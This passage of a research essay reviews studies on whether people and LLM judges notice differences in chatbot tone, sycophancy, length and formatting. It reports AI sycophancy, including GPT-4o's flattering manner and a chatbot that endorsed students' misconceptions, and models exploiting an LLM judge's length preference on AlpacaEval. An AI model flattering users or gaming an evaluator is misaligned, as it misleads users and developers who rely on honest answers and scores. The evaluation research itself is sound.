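Dunlap and colleagues applied this method to Chatbot Arena votes between Llama 3 70B and two stronger models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The scores predicted which model wrote an answer 80% of the time and which answer the user preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's answers were funnier, used more bold and italic text, gave more examples and commented less on ethics, and users tended to prefer all of these traits. But preferences varied by task, and answers with more humour and emotional language tended to win in writing tasks and lose in science and programming.

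*VibeCheck* opens with the claim that people who use several models for a long time can often tell which one wrote a reply. That is plausible, but Dunlap and colleagues didn't test it. The 80% figure comes from LLM judges and a classifier. They compared the system's findings with differences that 200 people had found between ChatGPT's and human answers, and most matched. The system missed two differences that the people had caught: ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, and it answered the literal question where humans inferred a hidden meaning.

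### Blind comparisons

In one of the more direct tests, Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 both replied. The evaluators wrote their own prompts on personal subjects, such as venting or sensitive life advice, and didn't know which model was which.

Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. If people liked the two models equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, though Surge AI calls it a clear preference. The nearly even split is also little help in judging whether people could tell the models apart. They may have noticed little difference, or they may have noticed one and disagreed about which model was better.

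The evaluators' more specific ratings are better evidence. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%, a gap far too large to be chance over 850 conversations. As a group, they noticed a difference in manner without knowing the models' names. But the form asked them about sycophancy, so they might not have mentioned it unprompted. They also found no sycophancy in 91% of GPT-4o's conversations, so a single reply would often not show a reader the difference.

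VentureBeat reported that a public website ran a similar blind vote between the two models. The site recorded which replies people liked, and the results users chose to post were split, so it doesn't settle the question either.

People can miss a lot when nobody prompts them to look for differences. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to debug programs with two chatbots, one after the other. Both ran on the same model, but one endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, the students relied more on bad advice and did worse.

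Afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything like sycophancy. Some sensed that one session had gone differently but blamed their own questions, and one said that being stuck in your own head makes it hard to notice. Students who used LLMs more were no more likely to spot the sycophancy.

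### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had a warm and sometimes flattering manner. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. Complaints filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost at once, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Many people said the new model was cold.

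A comparison by Android Authority illustrates what they meant. Asked whether lime could replace lemon in a recipe, GPT-4o ended with a cheerful offer to give more specific help once it knew the dish. GPT-5 asked what the recipe was and pointed out that roast chicken and lemon meringue pie are different matters. Both replies are useful and might well get the same score on a rubric for cooking advice.

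*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examined 1,332 Reddit complaints about GPT-5 from the model's first week and found that at least 406 of them, or 30.5%, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. By one estimate, such uses make up only 1.8% of ChatGPT's traffic.

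The reaction is good evidence that some people cared intensely about a model's manner, but weaker evidence that they could recognise it, because they all knew the model had changed. Lai's posts came from just 381 accounts, and many objected to losing a choice they had paid for. The system for choosing between models had also broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to an OpenAI announcement that Willison (2025) reproduces. OpenAI soon gave paying users GPT-4o back and promised a warmer GPT-5, as TechRadar's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* recounts. That shows the company took the complaints seriously, but it doesn't separate the complaints about tone from the rest.

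In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with three OpenAI models and had an LLM judge score every reply. Empathy averaged 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis and somewhat more willing to give risky advice. They conclude that users noticed these changes and mistook them for a loss of empathy.

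That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. GPT-5-mini is a smaller model than the GPT-5 that people were complaining about, and the instructions told every model to be warm. All three had a median empathy score of 9, which left the judge little room to separate them. Most importantly, no human raters scored the same replies, so the equal scores could mean either that the models were equally empathetic or that the judge missed something the users felt.

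### Why might people notice?

Long exposure to AI writing is the best supported explanation for how people tell answers apart by style. Models have stable habits, so someone who reads one model all day will see the same ones whatever the subject and can learn them. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared how often essays and Wikipedia entries used common words such as "the", "and" and "not". People's usage changed a great deal between the two kinds of writing, much more than ChatGPT's did.

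The contrast between Russell and colleagues' two groups fits this explanation, but their experts may also have been better readers to begin with. One expert who had never used Claude did much worse on its articles, catching 80% of them but also labelling 30% of the human-written articles as AI-generated, which is a d′ of about 1.4. Three others who didn't know Claude caught nearly all of its articles, so what they had learned from other models evidently carried over. It is still a conjecture that long use of one particular model teaches people to recognise that model and to notice when it changes.

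People who remember many answers could notice patterns that no single answer contains. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah. One article that quotes an Emily isn't odd, but the name starts to look strange after ten. Only one of the five experts used names as a clue, however.

However, people's memory for individual answers is poor. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 crowdworkers choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Many justified a choice they hadn't made. Wu's experiment doesn't test whether people might still learn a model's habits over months without remembering exact wording, just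 as they can recognise a friend's writing without being able to quote it.

Seeing two answers side by side should also help, because a reply that seems friendly on its own can look gushing beside a plainer one. Surge AI's evaluators saw both replies together, while Bo and colleagues' students used one chatbot after the other, and half of them noticed nothing. But the two studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. Seeing several versions may also inflate the differences people report, which is why *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a study of humour in chatbots, gave each participant only one. If so, side-by-side raters might object to things that would not bother an ordinary user, who sees one answer at a time.

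Finally, the person who asked the question knows what they wanted from the answer. One of Surge AI's evaluators asked about dating and complained that GPT-4o treated it as a highly sensitive subject: "I wanted practical advice." Others wanted to vent and got bullet points. Someone reading only the transcript might think either reply was appropriate. These comments make it plausible that the person who asked notices more than an onlooker, but nobody in the study rated other people's conversations. Bo and colleagues' students were also reading replies addressed to them, and being absorbed in the task seems to have made them notice less.

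### A test from food science

Preferences and complaints indirectly show whether people can tell two things apart. Food researchers have long used a more direct method, the triangle test. A taster gets three samples, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out, without having to say what the difference is or which sample is nicer.

With language models, a reader would see three answers to the same question, two from one model and one from another. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices* (2024) sets out a simple way to interpret the results, which assumes that a share p of the tasters can detect the difference and the rest guess. The proportion of correct answers, c, is then

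c = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = (3c − 1)/2

Suppose 60 readers judge one set of answers each. If they all guessed, about 20 would be right, and at least 27 would have to be right for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If 33 are right, c is 0.55 and p is 0.325, which means roughly a third of the readers could tell the models apart.

A second interpretation uses d′. *Fast likelihood evaluation for multivariate sensory discrimination models* (2026) describes a model in which each sample leaves a slightly random impression and the taster compares the three. If the taster picks the sample that seems furthest from the other two, they are right only about 42% of the time at a d′ of 1, and about 78% of the time even at a d′ of 3, so a modest score can reflect a real ability.

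The test needs some adapting because two answers from the same model can differ much more than two slices of the same carrot. Giving readers three small bundles of answers instead of three single ones would make a model's habits easier to see. The answers should also agree in substance, or readers could pick one out because of a factual mistake without considering its style. Removing the bold text and bullet points from half of the sets would show how much readers rely on formatting.

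A triangle test on two models could test all four explanations, but none of the studies above used one. Researchers could give the same sets of three answers to long-time users of one model and to newcomers. They could show the answers together or a day apart, and vary how many earlier answers people had read from each model. To find out whether being the person addressed matters, they could have both the person who wrote the question and a stranger judge the same three answers.

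## Can an LLM judge see the same differences, and why may its score leave them out?

A language model can also take a triangle test. Results from December 2026 suggest that the best models would now do well at one, so a judge may be able to detect a flattering tone even if its scores don't reflect it.

### What frontier models can recognise

Desai and colleagues gave models one text at a time with a zero-shot prompt, which contains instructions but no worked examples. The models couldn't search the web, and they had no list of possible authors and no samples of anyone's writing. They had three tasks:

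- decide whether a person or an AI came up with a text's ideas, and which of them wrote its prose
- name the AI model that wrote a text
- name the person who wrote a text

The prompt always asked the model to list numbered observations first, each with an exact quotation and a note of what it pointed to and how strongly. The model then weighed them, named the deciding factor and gave its answer.

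A test of whether models recognise AI writing used 36,427 documents, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI, the same as Pangram 4.1, a commercial AI-writing detector. Gemini wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written texts. Together, these results give a d′ of about 5.6, compared with 3.2 for the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study. However, the two studies used different texts, and one false alarm is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well.

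This ability is recent. On a smaller set of 860 documents, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (2026). Always answering "human" would have scored 50%. Fable 5.2 was least accurate (81%) when an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas, but the lightest of these edits typically changed only about 2% of the words.

Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call Claude*, found a similar gap between models on a different task. They asked four models to find where one person's writing ended and another's began in Reddit discussions, and told them to ignore changes of topic. Random guesses score about 0.50 on the measure they used, which balances missed changes against false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.55 on the easiest discussions and 0.51 on the hardest, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 and 0.66.

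The claim that language models can't detect style was therefore fair about GPT-4o but is now out of date. It may still be true of some judges, because not everyone grades with the best model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model from 2026, judged prose correctly only 71% of the time.

Naming the company behind an AI text is harder. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and asked five models who had written each one.

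| Model naming the company | Correct on texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Correct on texts from eight other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the mistakes may have happened because one model was trained on another's output. The top three models attributed at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, of training on Claude's output, which could have passed on Claude's style.

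Even the best models could almost never name the exact version that wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named it for none of the texts from the 24 models that came out in 2026. But a developer comparing a new version with the last one only needs to tell the two apart, which is easier than naming them, just as most people can hear that two strangers have different voices without knowing who they are. Desai and colleagues didn't test this easier task.

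A model can also recognise a text without using its tone. When Fable 5.2 correctly identified a story by Gemini 3 Flash, it cited the clipped, aphoristic endings and a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes, which few readers would care about. It added that the stylistic habits alone could fit several models. But the models' explanations also described each company's manner, and largely agreed with each other. They described GPT as hedging and pointing out gaps in the evidence, Claude as dryly witty and charitable to opposing views, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and clichés. So the models can put at least some differences in tone into words. It is less certain that they would do as well with replies to someone asking for advice, where flattery matters most.

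Naming a human author is a weaker test of style because the subject matter also helps identify the person. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews. In a separate check on 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the researchers for 12% of the papers when given only five topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text.

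### From a difference in tone to a difference in score

Tone affects a grade only if the judge detects the difference, treats it as relevant, and changes the score because of it. Desai and colleagues tested only detection, by asking directly about authorship, which ordinary grading prompts don't cover.

The two answers about the meal-box business both got ten out of ten. The judge might not have detected that the second answer gushes. It might have detected this but treated it as irrelevant, because the rubric covered only the sums and the remedy. Or, with a broader rubric, it might have assessed the second answer as slightly worse and still given both the same whole number. The scores are identical in all three cases, so they don't help a developer work out what to fix.

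An LLM judge is sometimes right to ignore tone. If its rubric covers only correctness, it should grade only correctness, and if the developer also cares about tone, the problem is the rubric. The 2023 prompt from Zheng and colleagues also leaves tone out. It is unclear how often a score misses a difference in tone because the rubric omits tone, rather than because the judge failed.

The wording of a prompt can also affect what a model notices. Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to give its observations before judging who had come up with a text's ideas. This raised its accuracy by more than 10 points on texts where an AI had written up a person's ideas. A judge that gives only a score and a one-line reason may miss things it could have found.

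### Habits that no single answer reveals

Even an LLM judge that is good at noticing style may miss a pattern that shows only across several articles. For example, the names Emily and Sarah kept appearing in Russell and colleagues' AI articles. A judge that scores each article in a separate prompt can't see that the names recur, so it has no reason to take off marks for them. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because none of them reflects the repetition.

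Frontier models pick up some information about other models' habits in training. The models in Desai and colleagues' study identified Gemini's habit of giving invented people the same few names, even though they read only one text at a time. But how much they pick up seems to depend on how long the other model has been around. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by three models from before mid-2025, but couldn't name any of the 2026 versions. An LLM judge could therefore easily miss a new habit in a new release, which is usually what a developer is testing.

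That is an inference, because none of these experiments compared a judge that reads 100 answers at once to one that reads them separately. But pooling does seem to help. Desai and colleagues profiled each company's style by collecting observations from many texts and keeping those that came up much more often for that company than for the others. *VibeCheck* also looks for differences across batches of answers.

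### "Be warm" as one rule among 57

The closest experiment on relevance is in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026). Six judge models checked 500 conversations between users and chatbots against a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. They first checked each conversation against one rule at a time. They then received all 57 rules together and had to give a verdict on each rule, followed by an overall verdict. Liao and colleagues repeated everything five times and averaged the results.

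Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when they appeared in the full list. The judges almost always became more lenient. Many of the largest changes were for style rules, including "Be warm", "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational", but judges were also more lenient about some of the most important safety rules.

The judge's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

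The judges' overall verdicts almost always matched the 57 individual verdicts in the same reply, so the leniency must have come from how they judged each rule rather than how they combined the results.

One chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this as a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules. In another case that Liao and colleagues posted, a chatbot urged someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. The judge GPT-OSS-120B detected this advice with either set of rules, but treated it as possibly encouraging illegal behaviour when it had one rule and as "encouraging safe behavior" when it had the full list.

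The stricter verdict isn't always right, because these rules have no answer key. Asking a judge only whether a reply is warm may make it more likely to find fault with a pleasant one. The experiment shows that the surrounding questions change how a judge applies a style rule, but human ratings of the same replies would be needed to show which version is closer to how readers feel.

Adding tone to a long rubric may therefore achieve less than the rubric's author expects. Making the judge write a verdict for every rule doesn't reliably solve this. It made three of the six judges more consistent and two less consistent than asking only whether the reply broke any rule. Training a judge to match its own single-rule verdicts worked better, and so did rewriting the rules to clarify how they fit together.

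Style can also influence a score when nobody asked the judge to consider it. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that style was the largest bias in the five judges tested, mostly as a preference for formatted text over plain prose. A judge could easily give too much weight to bold headings and too little to a condescending tone.

### Asking a judge opposite questions

In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) wanted to measure how well chatbots adapt their style to different users, so they needed a judge that could rate style separately from quality. They tested candidate judges by asking two opposite questions about the same replies: how well each reply followed a style instruction, such as being gentle, and how well it avoided following it.

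Both scores ran from 1 to 10, so they should add up to about 11. A reply that gets 8 for being gentle should get about 3 for avoiding gentleness. If s⁺ is the score for following the instruction and s⁻ is the score for avoiding it, the judge's error on a reply is |s⁺ + s⁻ − 11|. A judge that gives a reply 8 on both questions has an error of 5, and may be rating only how good the reply is. Spohn and colleagues also calculated the correlation between s⁺ and s⁻ across many replies, which should be close to −1.

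OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had consistently low errors and strong negative correlations. Of the other medium and large models Spohn and colleagues compared, only two, both from the Qwen family, were similarly suitable. Many otherwise capable judges may therefore be unreliable at rating a named style trait. But passing the test doesn't prove that a judge rates the trait accurately. A judge that mistook short replies for gentle ones could easily pass if it made the same mistake in both directions. Spohn and colleagues didn't compare these ratings with people's.

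With narrow questions, gpt-oss-120b's scores did vary with style. Each simulated user in the benchmark wanted replies that either had or avoided a certain trait. When Spohn and colleagues told a Qwen model what the user wanted, its reply beat one written without this information about 74% of the time, excluding ties.

### Too many qualities in one number

Broad questions gave different results. Spohn and colleagues had a Qwen model answer 100 prompts twice, first normally and then with an instruction to be warm. The judge's average score for overall quality was slightly lower for the warm replies, falling from 8.06 to 7.62. But its average score for how personalised the replies were rose from 1.90 to 3.92, although the researchers gave it no information about a user.

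The same change in manner doubled one score but barely changed the score for overall quality. Overall quality may in fact have changed very little, and the warm replies may have differed in their advice as well as their tone. Still, a developer who looked only at overall quality would have seen little sign that the model now sounded much more familiar.

Quality also affected scores meant to measure personalisation. A much smaller Qwen model scored 16% to 30% lower for personalisation than the large one, although neither had any information about the user. A judge asked one broad question can therefore miss a change in style, or report a change in quality as a change in style.

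Averaging and rounding can hide a difference in tone. Suppose a judge rates the two meal-box answers for accuracy, completeness, relevance, clarity and tone. The plain answer gets 8 for everything, and the gushing one gets 8 for the first four and 6 for tone. Their averages are 8.0 and 7.6, which both round to 8. A judge that gives a single score without rating each quality first may not weigh them equally, but tone is still only one of several things that affect the score.

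### Crowding at the top of the scale

If most answers get 8 or 9 out of 10, the scale has little room left to show small differences between them. This may have happened with Keeman and Keeman's empathy scores.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* has a more extreme example. Before training, the judge gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of worthless model-written critiques and 10% of equally worthless human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the model-written ones a score that high. The untrained judge may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. But other judge models had already filtered the model-written critiques, so the ones that remained may have been unusually likely to get high scores. Either way, a judge that gives 0.9 to a worthless critique has very little room left to score excellent answers above good ones.

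Scores can bunch together anywhere on a scale, not just at the top. Before choosing the ten traits for their benchmark, Spohn and colleagues had a judge rate 10,000 chatbot replies for 112 possible traits. They then calculated the entropy of the scores for each trait, which measures how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of replies that got a particular score. A judge that used all ten scores equally often would have an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and one that gave every reply the same score would have 0. Spohn and colleagues dropped any trait below 1.5 bits, which is roughly the entropy of using three scores equally often. This removed 24 of the 112 traits. The judge may have been unable to tell the replies apart on those traits, or the replies may really have been alike. Human ratings could show which, but the study doesn't include them.

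### The judge's own character

Companies now train their models to have a certain character, which may affect how the models grade. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and found that the judge's character affected the scores. Self-preference explained little of this effect, because judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family.

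Since the stories were the same, the shift must have come from the judges. A judge with a warm character might give warm stories higher scores, or it might score every story higher. The second is less of a problem, because adding half a point to every story leaves their order unchanged, while a shift that raises some stories more than others could change which model wins.

Garg is mainly concerned that a model and its judge may share blind spots. Earlier research suggests that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, which is a reason to have a closely related model monitor them. But that model may also have the same tendencies, and may fail to detect anything odd in a style that a human reader would find grating. Garg's finding of a small preference for stories by similar models makes this worth testing but doesn't establish it.

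### How to find out where the difference is lost

A researcher could find out which step fails by giving one judge the same pairs of answers with different prompts. The experiment might use 200 pairs that give the same facts and advice in a different tone, and another 200 that differ in wording but not in tone. Human raters would first confirm that the pairs were what they were supposed to be. The judge would then see every pair, in both orders, with each of these prompts:

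1. Do these answers differ in tone, and if so, which is warmer?
2. Score each answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality. (This prompt would not mention tone.)
3. Score each answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality, including whether the tone is right for the user.

Suppose the judge correctly identifies the warmer answer in 190 of the 200 pairs that differ in tone. With the ordinary grading prompt, the two scores differ by an average of 0.3 points, both for these pairs and for the pairs that don't differ in tone. This judge can detect tone but doesn't use it when scoring. The size of the gap matters more here than which answer wins, because a judge that scored the warmer answer higher in half of the pairs and lower in the other half would appear to ignore tone if we counted only wins.

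| Question about tone | Ordinary grading | Grading that mentions tone | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | No effect | No effect | The judge doesn't detect the difference |
| Mostly right | No effect | Larger gap | The judge doesn't treat tone as relevant unless asked |
| Mostly right | No effect | No effect | The judge gives tone too little weight, or the scale is too coarse |

The researcher could separate the two explanations in the last row by asking the judge to choose the better answer instead of scoring both. If tone affects its choices but not its scores, the scale doesn't show a difference that the judge can detect.

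Two studies have already done parts of this experiment. Liao and colleagues asked about style rules one at a time and in a long list, and Spohn and colleagues asked narrow and broad questions about warm replies. But neither study changed the tone while keeping the advice constant, and neither had people answer the same questions. The human raters should get all three prompts too, because a person concentrating on accuracy may also notice an odd tone but leave it out of the score.

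If the judge can't detect the difference, the developer needs to replace it or give it more answers at once. If it detects tone but leaves it out of the score, scoring tone in a separate question should help more than adding another line to a long rubric. If the scale is too coarse, the developer can keep the same judge and have it compare answers in pairs.

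## When style does move a judge's score, does it move people in the same way?

People may like bold headings, so a judge that gives extra credit for them may be right to do so. If a style feature sways the judge about as much as it sways people, the judge still predicts what people prefer. If it sways the judge much more, a developer who trusts the scores may choose a model that users like less. Telling these cases apart requires first finding out how much style matters to people.

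### Style in people's votes

The largest body of evidence is the votes on Chatbot Arena. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's everyday experience suggested otherwise.

The site's ratings come from a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths:

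P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers come close to 100%. (Multiplying a strength by about 174 converts it to Elo points.)

Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is a difference in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. The regression estimates the strengths and the weights together. If voters tend to pick the longer answer whichever model wrote it, the weight for length goes up, and a model that won many votes with long answers gets a lower strength estimate. The adjusted strength estimates how the model would do against an opponent that wrote in the same style.

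Li and colleagues used four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. The last three come from markdown, which chatbots use for formatting. For length, they divided the difference in length between the two answers by their combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

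*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled the tone of each reply, so even this analysis of human votes relies partly on a language model to judge style. The last column below converts each weight into the chance of winning against an otherwise equal opponent.

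| Feature | Weight (γ) | Chance of winning with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.020 | 50.5% |
| Bold text | 0.014 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | −0.004 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 49.9% |

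Neither post explains what one unit is. Li and colleagues write that the weights need normalising before anyone can compare them, which usually means measuring each feature in standard deviations. If they did that, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time instead of 50%, an advantage of about 41 Elo points. If the unit were the raw fraction, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only 52% of the time. Either way, length has a modest effect on any one vote. It can still change a ranking, because a model that always writes long answers gets the advantage in almost every match.

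The weights for tone are even harder to interpret, since a reply can't be one standard deviation more neutral. In the raw results, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive replies did so 59% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates don't control for other differences between replies, and the positive replies may also have been longer. When Chen and colleagues removed length and formatting from the regression, the weight for a very positive tone rose from 0.029 to 0.042, so part of the apparent effect of tone overlaps with those features.

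Both teams warn that their analysis is observational. They didn't assign answers to be long or short, and length often correlates with quality. For a reasoning question, working through the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The regression could then attribute to length what voters actually liked about the substance, and style control would unfairly lower the rating of a model that shows its working. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials to settle this.

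### A judge that liked length more than people did

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar correction to an LLM judge. AlpacaEval is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Its developers originally didn't correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

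Dubois and colleagues shifted an LLM judge's scores by changing one line of the answering model's prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The same change in instructions raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 9.2% to 24.4%.

Their correction predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

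P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · d)

Here θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d is the difficulty of the instruction. The weights φ and ψ show how much length and difficulty matter for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the method sets Δ to zero and recalculates the win rate as if both answers had been the same length.

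They also limited how large φ could become so that developers couldn't raise a model's score by cutting short its weak answers. Otherwise, the regression would attribute those losses to length and remove them from the score.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena ratings still included voters' liking for length, so if the judge and the voters had liked length equally, correcting only the judge's scores should have made the rankings less similar. They became more similar, which suggests that length had swayed the judge more than the voters. The evidence isn't strong, since an improvement this large could occur by chance about 7% of the time.

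### Sarcasm, errors and short answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked beyond length. They had judges give answers from a range of models an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities. They then calculated how closely the scores for each quality correlated with the overall scores across models. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

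The striking figure for style doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge that favors an answer for other reasons may also give it a high style score.

A second experiment is more informative because Feuer and colleagues changed the answers directly. They made one kind of change at a time to all of their top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge the results. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing them as much as possible cut it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer, such as by turning "always" into "never", cut it by only 13%.

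The changes weren't equal in size, since the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error only one. Feuer and colleagues also didn't ask people to rate the altered answers. Most people would dislike the sarcasm, and many would miss a single wrong fact.

In *Style Over Substance*, first posted in 2023, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models rate machine-generated answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then tried rating each quality separately, with its own Elo ranking. This noticeably improved the LLM judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers' ratings. The LLM judges could evidently recognise many of the errors once they had to consider accuracy by itself, while the crowdworkers may not have known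 which facts were wrong.

### Has length bias gone away?

These judges are now old, and some recent results suggest the problem has shrunk. Norman and colleagues measured a length bias below 0.011 (zero means no bias) for all 21 of their judges on the MT-Bench comparisons, though they warn against generalising from one pairwise rubric.

That warning matters because Soumik got very different results with some of the same models. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long on average but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 1. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and GPT-4o −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the shorter answer slightly more often, scoring −0.12.

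Llama 3.3 70B was also one of Norman and colleagues' judges, so progress between models can't explain why it had almost no length bias in one study and a strong one in the other. The two studies calculate bias differently, but the difference in the answers they use probably matters more. Two MT-Bench answers differ in many ways that can decide the verdict, while Soumik's pairs differ almost only in length, so even a slight preference for length can decide it. A developer comparing two versions of one model may well have pairs like Soumik's.

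All five of Soumik's judges favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. Given a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, each chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026 by rewriting answers and counting how often the verdicts flipped. Position bias had almost disappeared, but all five judges still had a bias related to length. Some changes to an answer's emotional tone also flipped nearly every judge's verdict, while others flipped almost none, so combining several judges would give little protection against this bias.

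### The same thirty pairs

In the most direct comparison, Soumik had two people and five LLM judges choose between pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose.

| Rater | Chose markdown | Chose plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
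| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Llama's figure understates its preference because it called about a quarter of the pairs a tie. In the remaining pairs, it chose markdown 96% of the time. GPT-4o chose markdown 57% of the time when its ties are excluded, the same rate as the people.

The results come from only 30 pairs and two people, one of whom was Soumik, who knew what the study was about. A third person picked the first answer every time, and Soumik left those ratings out. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, and even that doesn't account for how much other people might differ from these two. Soumik and the other person agreed on just 53% of the pairs, which is what we would expect from two people with no strong preference.

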